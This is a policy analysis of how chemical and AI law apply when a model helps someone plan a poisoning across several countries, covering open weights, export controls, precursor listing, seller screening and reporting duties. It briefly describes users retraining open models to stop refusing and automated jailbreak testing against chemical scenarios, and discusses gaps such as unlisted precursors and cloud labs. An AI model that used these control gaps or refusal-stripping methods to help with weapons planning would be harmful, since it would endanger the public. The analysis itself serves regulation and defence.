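The case of the three poisoned colleagues was set in one legal system at a time, but a real case could involve several. Suppose a company in country A develops a model, and a hosting company in country B runs it and sells access. A user in country C asks how to make a poison, T, and gets a route that needs two unlisted ingredients. A supplier in country D posts both to the user's home.

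| Party | Authorities that can reach it most easily | Evidence it probably holds | When it could be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in A | A's courts, and its AI regulator if it has one | Training records, safety tests, known weaknesses | If it neglected tests or safeguards that the law required |
| Host in B | B's police and courts | The conversation, account, payment and connection records | If it switched off a filter, or kept serving a user whose plan its staff knew about |
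| User in C | C's police | The chemicals, equipment, laptop and phone | If they made T, or tried to, in order to harm people |
| Supplier in D | D's police and chemical regulator | The order, delivery address and any stated use | If it knew what the ingredients were for, or ignored a duty to check |

### Who can act, and when

C's police are in the strongest position once someone has fallen ill. They can arrest the user, search the house, and identify the host and the supplier from the laptop's chat history and the parcel label. To get the host's records, they normally have to send a formal request through both governments, which often takes months. A host that deletes conversations after 30 days might have nothing left by then. If B and C have both joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, C can ask B to preserve the records while the request goes through.

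The Chemical Weapons Convention also helps, because Article VII requires member states to give each other legal assistance and to apply their criminal laws to their own nationals abroad. This is most useful against someone who has made T or tried to. If the user has only saved the instructions, a country with an offence like Britain's could prosecute, but B might have no such offence and refuse to hand over the conversation.

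Preventing the attack is much harder, because no one knows about both the user's question and the purchase. The host receives a question about a poison, much like those it gets from students and novelists, and can't tell whether the user has bought anything. The supplier receives an order for two ordinary chemicals, and because neither is on a list, it may have had no duty to ask what they were for. Even if the host wanted to warn the police, it would have to work out which country's police to call, and connection records can indicate the wrong country.

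The user bears most of the responsibility because only the user meant to hurt anyone. How the rest is divided between the developer and the host depends largely on who controlled the safeguard that failed. If the developer supplied a filter and the host switched it off to save money, the host is the obvious company to hold responsible. If the filter was running but missed the question, investigators would look at how the developer had built and tested it. The two companies can agree by contract who pays, but the contract can't release them from their duties to a regulator.

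The victims' prospects in a civil case also depend on which country's law applies. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court that takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. If A were China and its law applied, the victims would have to show both that the company's model had contributed to their injuries and that the company was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous an AI system is, the greater the duty of care on developers and providers, relative to users.

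### How open weights change the case

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's weights, and the user runs a copy at home. There is then no host in B to provide the best early evidence. The website that distributed the weights may have a record of the download but not of the questions, and the developer learns nothing. C's police can still search the laptop, but they need a reason to, and the supplier's records may be the only sign of the plan outside the user's home.

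For now, size limits who can run a large open model on their own computer. Beam, the open model that Reflection released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at two bytes each. The most compressed version needs roughly a quarter of that, still far too much for an ordinary laptop. A user could rent a server instead. The rental company would have their payment details but would not normally read the prompts. Smaller models run on cheaper machines but generally contain less knowledge.

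Hosted filters no longer apply, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users also weakened a model's safety training by accident. For example, a firm in a fifth country might adapt the model to teach school chemistry, damage its refusals without noticing, and publish the new version. If the user in C downloaded that version, the original developer could point to refusals that had worked, and the teaching firm could say it had never meant to remove them.

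Licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control. According to Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A developer can sue over a breach only if it can find the person responsible and a court willing to hear the claim. Reflection released Beam under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose, although Reflection also publishes a usage policy.

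Governments also lose control over open models. Anthropic could obey the American order of June 2026 by switching off two hosted models. If country A gave a similar order about an open model, the developer could take down its download page, but copies in countries B and C would keep working.

### What open weights are good for

Researchers can examine an open model directly. The study that measured how much hazardous and ordinary virology questions overlap inside a model depended on recording the network's internal state, which outsiders usually cannot do with a hosted model. Researchers can also retest an open model years later, after a company would have retired a hosted version.

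Open weights also protect privacy, because users can keep their data on their own machines. A drug company may not want to send an unpublished compound to a server abroad, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records. But a poisoner gets the same privacy, and the evidence is missing in C because no outside company can see the poisoner's questions.

Open models also give customers more choice. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that many American companies were already adopting Chinese open models because they cost less. The day before Reflection released its open model Beam, Meta released an even larger one. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. An open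 model also protects its users from a foreign government's decision to cut off access.

These benefits are hard to value. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open models. They cite a European estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but that figure covers far more than AI. They also report that the software site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. That growth suggests that people find open AI tools useful, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from them or how much would be lost if developers published only less capable models.

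### Does one more open model add much risk?

Reflection based its decision to release Beam on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The argument is that a person who wants harmful advice will use the best model they can get. If they can already download a similar or better one, withholding Beam would not stop them, but it would deprive everyone else of the benefits. Under Reflection's framework, a model's effect is "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

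Beam fits this argument quite well, because a poisoner would have little reason to choose it over the Chinese model GLM-5.3. On the WMDP chemistry questions, Beam scored roughly 15 points below the three best open models, all Chinese. GLM-5.3, the top scorer, also refused or redirected fewer harmful requests about chemical weapons in Reflection's tests, at 73.6% compared with 86.2% for Beam.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against 50 chemical scenarios, with up to 200 attempts at each. Few attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke fewer than half of the scenarios. However, Gray Swan tested the model as released, and the report does not describe a test of a version retrained to comply.

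Filtering the training data could have limited what such a version knew. Reflection describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material, and plans to target individual harms in future models. Its conclusion about chemistry therefore relies heavily on the WMDP score, which measures knowledge whether or not a model would refuse. That score is imprecise because the test is so short that chance alone could move a result like Beam's by nearly five percentage points in either direction.

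The shifting baseline is a larger problem. Suppose that books and search engines give a novice 100 points of help, and that developers treat an increase of up to 5% over the best open model as immaterial. If each new model uses the full allowance, the total grows like compound interest:

| Releases, each 5% above the last | Help available to a novice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 163 |
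| 20 | 265 |

In this invented example, 20 small increases more than double the help available. A stricter rule that no release may exceed the best open model would stop the growth only if everyone followed it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. After that, careful companies can truthfully say that their own models add nothing. The least cautious capable developer, in any country, can therefore raise the baseline for all the others.

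Developers already use one another's models as baselines. In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with the open models then available. Meta later used gpt-oss as one of the comparison models for its own open coding model, and Reflection did the same for Beam. Beam can now serve as a baseline too, and Reflection is already training a larger model. Similarly, under the EU's code of practice, companies need not secure the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

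It is unclear whether this has raised the risk from chemistry. The best open models' WMDP chemistry scores have not risen since 2025, but multiple-choice questions would not detect improvements in planning or in diagnosing a failed experiment. Total risk can also rise without any gain in knowledge, for instance if a new model is cheaper to run or easier to retrain.

A fixed baseline, like the one Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, would reveal a gradual rise. However, Reflection could not use it to judge whether withholding Beam would achieve anything while GLM-5.3 was free to download. Developers need the marginal comparison to decide on a single release, while governments need the fixed baseline to measure the cumulative change across many releases.

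### China's draft export controls

Because the strongest open models are Chinese, the baseline depends partly on what China lets its companies publish. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry says the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua.

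Hosted access falls outside the proposed controls. If A in the four-country case were China, the draft would treat the ways a restricted model could reach people abroad as follows:

| How the model reaches people abroad | Does the draft require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | No |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No |
| On servers abroad | Yes, but the licence can be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own overseas cloud |
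| As a new open-source release | Yes, but the licence is automatic and nearly immediate |
| Through weights or papers that are already public | No |

The user in C could therefore question a model on a Chinese website without anyone exporting a controlled technology. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted foreigners' access to hosted models. The draft would also do little to slow open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the automatic licence for new releases gives officials a record without requiring a test of the model's knowledge of chemistry.

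The ministry did give misuse as one of its reasons. Xie and Huang quote a spokesperson warning about what could happen if non-state actors obtained AI that writes malicious code. The draft would ban exports of that technology and restrict exports of tools that help find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other proposed export bans, which cover the core technology of models trained with sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. These items concern hacking and state security, not chemical synthesis.

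The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), already requires companies to register before they export any listed technology. They must name the recipient, the country, the technology and its intended use. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October for open releases and overseas licensing, according to an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Naming the recipient makes sense for a sale to one company, but anyone can download an open release.

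### Cloud laboratories

If hosts and developers cannot see what the user is doing, the purchase of ingredients is one of the few warning signs left. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers elsewhere, could weaken that sign. A student could test a method for making aspirin without buying or touching any chemicals, by entering each step in the laboratory's software. Robots and technicians would then carry out the steps and send back measurements such as the yield and purity.

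In the four-country case, a laboratory in a fifth country could buy from the supplier in the user's place. It would buy ingredients in bulk, under its own name, for dozens of clients. An established laboratory would easily pass the customer checks in the EU's rules on explosives precursors. The seller's records would show an ordinary order from a well-known customer, and the user in C would not appear in them. A regulator who looked only at sales would see how much the laboratory had bought, but not which client had asked for what.

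The laboratory knows much more than the seller. It has the client's name, the instructions and the materials, and it can analyse the product. It could also run a check like ChemGuard-MS on its clients' instructions. However, none of the five chemical control instruments specifically requires laboratories to screen remote clients' instructions. A laboratory that does only part of a project may also not know how the client plans to use the result.

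Laboratories would need very good screening if they shipped finished chemicals to anyone who could pay. In the earlier invented example, novices with a model had 800 workable plans per 1,000 attempts but only eight successes. If a laboratory could supply the materials and carry out those plans without fail, it would have to reject 99% of the workable harmful orders to keep the total at eight. If it rejected 90%, 80 attempts would succeed.

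Real laboratories can make misuse much harder by limiting which chemicals and procedures they offer, accepting only companies and universities as clients, and sending back data without shipping the product. A client who receives only data may learn that a route works, but would still have to obtain the ingredients and repeat the work to get any of the chemical.

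## Which changes to chemical controls would narrow the gap?

Someone who gets a synthesis route from a model still has to buy the ingredients or pay a laboratory to do the work. Chemical controls apply at that point, so they work the same way whether the route came from a hosted chatbot, an open-weight model or a library book. The possible changes differ in whether they cover routes through unlisted ingredients, how well they work across borders, and how much they burden lawful users.

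| Change | Does it cover unlisted routes? | Does it work across borders? | What does it cost lawful users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster listing | Only after officials have noticed the ingredient | Only where each country adopts the listing | Licences and secure storage for the few companies that use the chemical |
| Listing whole families | Yes for close relatives of known precursors, no for unrelated or everyday chemicals | Partly, since several large countries already do it | Notifications for researchers, and doubt about which compounds count |
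| Listing by biological effect | It covers new poisons, but mostly not their ingredients | Only if countries agree on how to measure or predict the effect | Potentially high, because many medicines and pesticides would match |
| Wider duties on sellers | Yes, if the duties extend to unlisted chemicals | Weakly, because a seller abroad follows its own law | Low for specialist chemicals, high for everyday goods |
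| Screening by firms that work to order | Yes, if they look beyond the lists | Only if firms elsewhere screen too | Delays, and less confidentiality |

### Faster listing

EU Delegated Regulation 2026/314 brought nine more drug precursors under control on 18 September 2026. Eight are used to make synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, and the ninth is used to make amphetamine. According to the EU Drugs Agency, authorities dismantled 53 synthetic cathinone production sites in the EU in 2023, most of them in Poland.

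The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 9.2.2026 amending Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* (2026) shows how long an uncontroversial listing takes. Member states generally supported the proposal, the public consultation drew one comment in favour and one against, and no trading partner objected. National experts discussed it in April 2025, and the Commission adopted it ten months later. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 April 2026, entered into force on 18 May and began to bind companies in September, more than 17 months after the experts' meeting.

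The last four months of the delay were deliberate, to give lawful traders and users of the nine chemicals time to meet the new requirements. Drug companies use one to make an antidepressant and another to make a muscle relaxant, and laboratories keep all nine as reference samples for identifying unknown substances. The Commission put the chemicals in the strictest category, so anyone who trades in or uses them needs a licence, secure storage and permission for each import or export. It acknowledged that medicine makers and their suppliers would face extra costs but did not estimate them.

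Officials could therefore save the most time before adoption. The proposed new EU law on drug precursors includes an urgent procedure and real-time reporting of large seizures, both meant to shorten that stage. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), Members of the European Parliament also want to let individual countries temporarily restrict a dangerous new substance. The Commission would have three months to decide whether the whole EU should act.

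Faster listing helps control a repeated trade but does little against a single attempt, because even a very fast procedure needs something to start it. For these nine chemicals, that was a rise in seizures. Someone planning a single poisoning might never cause such a rise, and officials would then learn which ingredients mattered only after the attack.

A listing also has no force abroad unless other countries adopt it. The British government's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) explains that Great Britain has its own amended version of the EU precursor rules, so an EU decision does not automatically bind sellers there.

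### Listing whole families

The European Commission's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (December 2025) proposed replacing the EU's two drug-precursor laws with one that could list groups of related chemicals. This would make it harder for producers to evade each new listing by switching to a similar chemical.

Under the proposal, a group entry would describe a base molecule and a limited number of precise changes to it. The Commission considered a broader version with many more permitted changes, but some member states doubted that they could enforce it. For example, a base molecule with two variable positions and five permitted groups at each covers 25 compounds, while one with four positions and ten groups at each covers 10,000. Customs laboratories would have to recognise any compound an entry covers, and companies would have to check their catalogues for all of them.

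Designer precursors would get their own category, with a ban on trade, possession and use. The ban would have exceptions because researchers sometimes need these compounds, and someone may later find another lawful use. The European Commission's *New rules on drug precursors* (2026), a reply to an EU advisory committee, describes them. A researcher who wants a small quantity would have to notify the authorities five days before first buying or holding it. Every organisation would have to do this, however small the quantity. Larger quantities and other lawful uses would need a licence. If a designer precursor proves to have a real industrial use, the Commission and member states would consider moving it to another category or exempting it.

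Five days is a short wait for a planned project, but it could be awkward for a chemist who makes dozens of new compounds a month and has to check whether each one belongs to a banned family. The EESC's advisory opinion, *New rules on drug precursors*, warns of legal uncertainty for research laboratories. The committee asked for a technical help service that could quickly confirm whether a ban covers a variant, and for universities to pay lower licence fees or none. Companies had asked the Commission for similar certainty, ideally a machine-readable registry number for every banned substance. That is hard to combine with family listing, since a family can include compounds that nobody has made or numbered. The Commission plans a free public database to help companies work out which compounds an entry covers.

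The European Commission expects the ban and wider listing to raise enforcement costs by about 10%. It also expects companies to spend a one-time total of about €7.7 million checking that they do not stock newly banned compounds. That is about €1,900 for each of the roughly 4,000 businesses with an active licence or registration, although other companies might also need to check. The proposal would still save businesses and authorities an estimated €25.27 million a year overall, but those savings come from digital paperwork and dropped reporting duties rather than from the ban.

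Family listing has a better chance of working internationally than a list that only the EU keeps. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China have already extended controls to families or derivatives of some precursors, and the UN took a similar approach in its 2024 listings. Countries could still define a family differently, which would leave some compounds legal in one country and banned in another.

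The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. Parliament announced on 4 November that two of its committees had backed an amended version by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position the same day, according to Cuomo's *Consiglio UE* (2026). By 13 November the two sides had reached joint negotiations, according to BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2026), an automated legislative tracker. Its summary says that most of the new rules would apply three years after the law enters into force. If that happened in early 2027, most of the rules would not bind companies until 2030, and drug producers may have changed ingredients several times by then.

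In the example of a banned substance with three routes, family listing helps if someone tries to replace the controlled ingredient A with a close chemical relative. It doesn't cover the route from D and E if neither resembles a listed precursor. A model that plans backwards from the finished molecule can propose either kind of route. The EU proposal covers only drug precursors, so governments would need separate changes to control the ingredients of poisons and explosives in the same way.

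### Listing chemicals by what they do

A list based on structure can miss a new compound that harms the body in the same way as a listed one. In 2025, Jogalekar proposed a "function first" approach, in which regulators would judge possible chemical weapons by their biological effects. Computer programs would look for molecules whose three-dimensional shape and electrical charge resemble those of known agents, even if their structural formulas differ. Other programs would predict toxicity. A result above a set threshold, for instance in a test on the enzyme that nerve agents block, would mark the compound for investigation.

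He also wanted the schedules to include plausible routes to each agent, especially those that use unscheduled precursors. Under his proposal, the OPCW would do much more research of its own and work with AI companies, perhaps with early access to unrestricted models. The OPCW has made a start, working with four academic institutions in 2025 to explore how AI could predict chemical warfare agents.

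Because the general purpose criterion already covers unlisted poisons, listing chemicals by effect would mainly add routine duties, such as declarations and inspections, that do not depend on proving intent. This would help inspectors at a factory making a new agent. It would do less to control precursors, which need not be poisonous. Two precursors that are harmless until combined would both pass a toxicity test. Only the proposal to map synthesis routes deals directly with unlisted precursors.

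Listing by effect also makes it harder for people to know what the law requires. A company can look up a name or compare a structure with a family entry, but a predicted effect depends on the program and can change with an update. Suppose the law controls every compound with a danger score above 0.70, and compound X scores 0.71 in March but 0.68 after a software update in April. A warehouse holding X would need a licence in March but not in April, although the compound itself had not changed. A court would be reluctant to convict anyone on that basis. Laboratory measurements are steadier, but someone has to make the compound first, and different laboratories would have to get similar results.

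Many harmless or useful compounds would match too. Several dementia medicines and many insecticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a threshold based on that enzyme would have to allow for dose, strength and use. As with chatbot filters, even an accurate program would flag mostly harmless compounds. In a hypothetical catalogue of 50,000 compounds, 20 are dangerous but not yet listed. A program that finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 1,000 harmless compounds, more than 50 for each dangerous one it finds. Experts could review the flagged compounds over a few months, since the catalogue changes slowly, but a law that controlled them all automatically would burden lawful trade in the harmless ones.

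It is also unclear whether predicted effects improve detection. In the ChemGuard-MS study, adding predicted effects did not help the screening program catch more newly controlled compounds. The study mostly covered medicines and psychoactive drugs, so predictions might work better for nerve agents, whose action on the body is well understood. Still, the result is a reason to test such programs on past cases before writing them into law.

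Publishing the predictions could create the danger that regulators want to prevent. The Convention's schedules are public, so adding plausible routes beside each agent would show readers which unlisted ingredients to look for. A list of untested compounds with high predicted toxicity would be a less practical guide, but it could still help a state or a well-equipped group choose a research project. The European Commission has faced a milder form of this problem with drug precursors. Its planned database would name precursors publicly but show only authorities how criminals use them, because those details could help drug producers. The Commission also withheld a document accompanying its 2020 evaluation of the precursor rules for security reasons.

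Regulators could keep the predictions private and use them to decide what to study. Experts would review the most worrying compounds, and governments would then list some of them by name or family, as they do now. In the meantime, customs officers and selected suppliers could get confidential warnings. A warned seller could question a buyer, but governments could not fairly prosecute a buyer for ignoring a list the buyer could not see. This approach would make listing earlier and better informed without creating a new legal category, though the public entries would still reveal something about what worried the experts.

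### Duties on sellers

Governments can ask chemical sellers to check who the customer is, report suspicious purchases, or sell only to licence holders. Licensing needs a list, because buyers have to know in advance which chemicals require a licence. Customer checks and reports can also cover unlisted chemicals, provided sellers know how to recognise an odd order.

Current EU drug-precursor law combines these duties and varies them by risk. Depending on the category, a company may need a licence or registration, secure premises and a named officer responsible for compliance. It must report suspicious transactions and keep records for three years. It can sell some chemicals only to customers who hold a licence or registration. The Commission's proposal would let sellers of the most sensitive chemicals verify those customers digitally.

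The MEPs' version goes further. Companies would have to report suspicious transactions, thefts and significant disappearances involving unlisted precursors as well as listed ones. This might catch a sale of D or E if the seller recognised the chemical as a possible precursor. Online marketplaces would have to check a seller's authorisation before its listing goes live, and remove listings or suspend sellers that break the rules. The Brussels Times reports that they could face penalties for failing to do so. The authorisation check would not catch sales of D or E, because unlisted chemicals need no authorisation.

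The best evidence that point-of-sale checks can work comes from the American rules on cold medicines, which reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories. Shop assistants could apply those rules without knowing any chemistry, because the rules covered a known ingredient in a recognisable product and set a fixed limit for each customer.

Evidence on reporting is weaker. In 2023, EU authorities received about one report of a suspicious transaction for every twelve licensed or registered companies. Suspicious orders may be rare, or companies may overlook them, but some countries received no reports at all, which suggests that at least some sellers are not looking or do not know whom to tell. No figures show how many of the reports led to an arrest or kept chemicals out of an illicit laboratory. A country that extended the reporting duty to unlisted chemicals would do well to publish such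 figures, so that sellers could learn which details had proved useful.

Everyday goods are much harder to cover. Suppose a million people a year buy D, a cleaning product, and ten of them intend harm. If shop staff noticed half of those ten and wrongly suspected one in a thousand of everyone else, they would report five dangerous buyers and about 1,000 innocent ones. Every shop that sells D would also have to train staff and fill in forms. Stricter limits would inconvenience nearly a million households and would not stop any of the ten who needed only a normal household amount.

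Combinations of purchases are more informative. If 2,000 people buy E and only 20 buy both D and E, police could reasonably look at all 20. But when different shops sell the two products, neither shop sees the combination. To find it, the authorities would need a central record of ordinary purchases, linked to names, and a secret list of suspicious pairs. Most of the people in that record would have bought the products for household uses such as cleaning. For goods like these, governments may do better to control only concentrated or bulk forms, as the EU does with some explosives precursors, and to accept that synthesis from household amounts will remain possible.

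Duties on sellers also have limited reach abroad. A buyer can order from a country with weaker rules, and the customs officer who opens the parcel may find an unlisted chemical with an accurate label. Officials in exporting countries can act before the goods leave. In September 2026 China made permits compulsory for exports of 18 listed substances to three countries, according to China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026). Such controls affect foreign buyers but cover only listed substances.

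In the United States, Congress could also revive CFATS, but that programme never covered small purchases.

### Firms that make chemicals or run experiments to order

A custom-synthesis firm makes compounds to a client's specification, often because they aren't sold in any catalogue. Like a cloud laboratory, it knows far more about an order than a shop does. It has the compound's structure, the quantity and the client's name, and a chemist usually studies the order before quoting a price.

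A useful screening duty would require both kinds of firm to look beyond the lists. They would verify the client and the stated use, compare the compound with listed substances and families, and ask what a chemist could make from it in one or two further steps. They would hold doubtful orders for expert review, refuse those with no convincing explanation, and report serious cases.

Companies that make DNA to order already do something similar, comparing orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. Chemistry is harder to screen in one respect. An ordinary chemical ingredient may be worrying only because of what the client plans to add to it, whereas a long stretch of a dangerous virus's genome is worrying on its own.

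ChemGuard-MS blocked or held about a quarter of requests to make or obtain harmless compounds, which gives a rough idea of the burden. At that rate, a custom firm with 40 orders a week would have to review ten of them. At an hour each, the reviews would take more than a day of a chemist's time every week, which would be a real cost for a small firm but probably bearable for one that charges thousands of pounds per order. An automated laboratory that received 10,000 such requests a day would have to review about 2,500, too many to do by hand. It would need better records of its clients and materials, a narrower range of permitted chemistry, or both.

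Clients can also divide a route between firms, which is common in lawful drug development because firms specialise. One firm makes an intermediate, another finishes the compound and a third tests it. Each may know too little to judge the whole project. Firms could share the names of clients whose orders they had refused, but a university group could then lose access to every supplier because one reviewer misunderstood its work. Sharing the ordered structures would reveal more, but drug companies pay these firms partly to keep such structures secret. A trusted agency could compare orders without showing them to competitors, but it would become a target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

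National screening rules would leave a similar gap between countries, because a client refused in one could try a firm in another. Large drug companies could reduce this problem without waiting for a treaty. They buy from contract firms around the world and could refuse to use any that did not screen other clients' orders to an agreed standard. This would not put pressure on firms that never work for large drug companies.

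Little public evidence exists on how many harmful orders these firms receive or how many they already refuse, so governments cannot yet estimate how much a screening duty would prevent. To find out, an inspector could agree with a group of firms to treat a harmless compound, such as aspirin, as restricted for a month, then order it and its ingredients under various names. The results would show which firms ask questions, which checks detect a buyer who splits the ingredients between suppliers, and how many ordinary customers the checks delay.

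## Which duties on developers and agreements between states would narrow it?

A company that runs a chatbot can sometimes read a plan that no seller of chemicals would see. Governments could require such companies to test their models on chemistry, check who is asking for the most sensitive help, and report serious threats. They could also connect chemical regulators with AI regulators and agree on common rules with other countries. User checks and threat reports would help only with hosted models.

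### Testing chemistry before release

European and Californian laws already require the largest developers to assess chemical risk, but the developers largely choose their own tests. A more specific duty could name the abilities they must test. For the gap in chemical law, the main one is finding a route that avoids a restricted ingredient, and testers can measure it with a harmless target. They could tell a model that a particular ingredient is unavailable, ask for another way to make a food flavouring, and have a laboratory try the answer. Novices with only a search engine would attempt the same task for comparison. To test the safeguards, the developer could treat the flavouring as forbidden for a week and count how many requests for it the filter missed.

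A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers raised a related idea in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, March 2026). A 2025 study of biological models by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues had proposed "red-flag" tests for abilities that could significantly help someone cause mass harm. The working group thought companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses might run similar tests before release. It listed this as a possible measure but did not include it in its formal recommendations.

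The closest things to a trial so far are Amazon's study, in which novices wrote attack plans, and the ratings that three chemists gave Mythos 5.1. The two evaluations used different methods and scales, so nobody can compare the two models' results. A common test would at least make that comparison possible.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt that testing a general-purpose model by itself can reveal much about harm, because its behaviour depends on later fine-tuning, the prompts people write and the organisation that uses it. They criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for asking developers to judge before release whether a model could enable critical harm. In chemistry, a model that fails to find a synthesis route when tested might succeed later, once somebody has connected it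 to a synthesis planner.

Developers can address part of this problem by testing the whole product, including its tools, and repeating the test after major changes. Regulators should not treat a low score as proof of safety, since a better prompt might have raised it. A high score is much more reliable evidence of what the model can do, and a law could use it to trigger stronger safeguards.

### Verified access for professional chemists

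Stronger safeguards block more legitimate work. Under verified access, a company keeps strict filters for the public but gives fuller answers to professionals whose identity, employer and purpose it has checked. The OPCW's working group lists such checks among the possible measures for synthesis tools. Anthropic plans such a scheme for biology researchers.

Chemistry has a practical advantage here, because many professionals who handle controlled substances already have licences. A firm that lawfully makes a controlled painkiller could give the developer its licence number, and the developer could confirm it with the issuing authority. The firm's chemists would then get full answers about that painkiller, while the ordinary filter would still apply to everything else. This would fix one weakness of the ChemGuard-MS filter, which would block a licensed manufacturer like anyone else. Unlisted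 ingredients need no licence, so for those the developer would have to rely on the employer and a description of the project.

People in small laboratories and poorer countries are the most likely to lose out. If an application takes 40 hours of paperwork, that is just over a minute per chemist at a company with 2,000 chemists, but more than 13 hours per chemist at a laboratory with three. A university in a poor country may have no compliance office, and its staff may use personal email addresses. They may also have fewer experienced colleagues to ask, so they lose more when a model doesn't answer. Political decisions can also exclude them. The American order of June 2026 would have required a licence for every foreign user of two Anthropic models, regardless of their credentials.

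Other institutions could vouch for these chemists. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must have a national authority, which could confirm that a laboratory exists and does lawful work. A professional society could do the same for a freelance chemist, and several developers could accept the same approval. But national authorities vary greatly in capacity. About 90 countries send declarations to the OPCW, and according to the working group, nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten. An office that works on paper may take weeks to answer a developer's query. Applicants would need a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, particularly where officials might favour friends or punish critics.

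Verification also would not stop a qualified person with bad intentions. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included university-trained chemists. Developers would still have to limit each account to its stated project and watch for questions well outside it.

### When should a company call the police?

In the ChatGPT cases of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI suspended users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons, but it did not tell the authorities. A reporting duty could apply once an employee has read a conversation and reasonably believes that somebody is in serious danger. The company would then have to send the relevant messages to a named police contact within a day.

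China already has a duty like this for generative AI, and some other laws come close. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though lawyers could dispute whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. American law lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but generally does not require it. California's 24-hour rule for AI developers usually would not cover a threat that has not yet hurt anyone.

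How well a duty works depends mostly on when it applies. The earlier invented example had 100 malicious questions among 10 million. If each came from a different user, three possible rules would give these results:

| Invented rule | Malicious users reported | Innocent users reported | Malicious users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everyone the first filter flags | 95 | 99,999 | 5 |
| Report everyone a second filter also flags | about 90 | about 1,000 | about 10 |
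| Report only if a reviewer finds a named target or an attempt to buy ingredients | 30 | 5 | 70 |

Police could properly investigate 35 people, but not 100,000. The third rule would probably have covered the user who got instructions for a toxic substance and then said they wanted to kill their parents. It would miss users who keep their plans to themselves, as most malicious users do in this example.

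False reports do particular damage in this field. People ask about poisons because they are writing a crime novel, because a child has swallowed something, or because they are thinking of suicide. A police visit could frighten the first two and endanger the third, who needs a crisis service. A company fined for each missed threat would also have reason to read more conversations and report anything doubtful. Toxicologists might then stop using hosted models, and poisoners could move to open-weight ones.

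A well-drafted law can limit these effects. American law on child sexual abuse images requires online providers to report what they find but not to search for it, and a threat-reporting law could do the same. It could punish companies only for knowingly ignoring a serious threat, protect decisions made in good faith, and require police to delete reports that lead nowhere. Companies could publish how many reports they made and how many proved justified. These safeguards would not make reporting safe in a country where the police pursue critics of the government, so a company would need the right to refuse to report there.

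A report is also more useful if somebody can compare it with what sellers know. If the same person asked about a poison and ordered two possible ingredients, police would have good reason to visit.

### Bringing chemical and AI regulators together

That comparison requires two sets of officials who currently have little reason to talk to each other. A formal agreement between them could name a contact in each agency, arrange the necessary security clearance for some staff, and set out what each side must share. Customs officers who began seizing an unlisted chemical, D, could alert the AI regulator, which would ask developers whether their models were recommending D. Conversely, if tests showed that several models had started to suggest the same unlisted ingredient, the chemical regulator could warn suppliers before anyone had used it.

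One possible channel is the EU's AI Act, which lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Chemists on the panel could use that power. In the United States, CISA is the natural partner on the chemical side, but it has lost most of its chemical security staff.

Sharing creates more places where secrets can leak. A file of workable routes through unlisted ingredients would be very valuable to a thief, and companies would not want their unreleased models discussed in several government offices. The agencies could avoid much of this risk by sharing results but not the routes. A government laboratory could put its own questions to a model on a secure system and give the company only the score and the type of failure. The company would learn less about how to fix the fault, but no file of routes would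 leave the laboratory.

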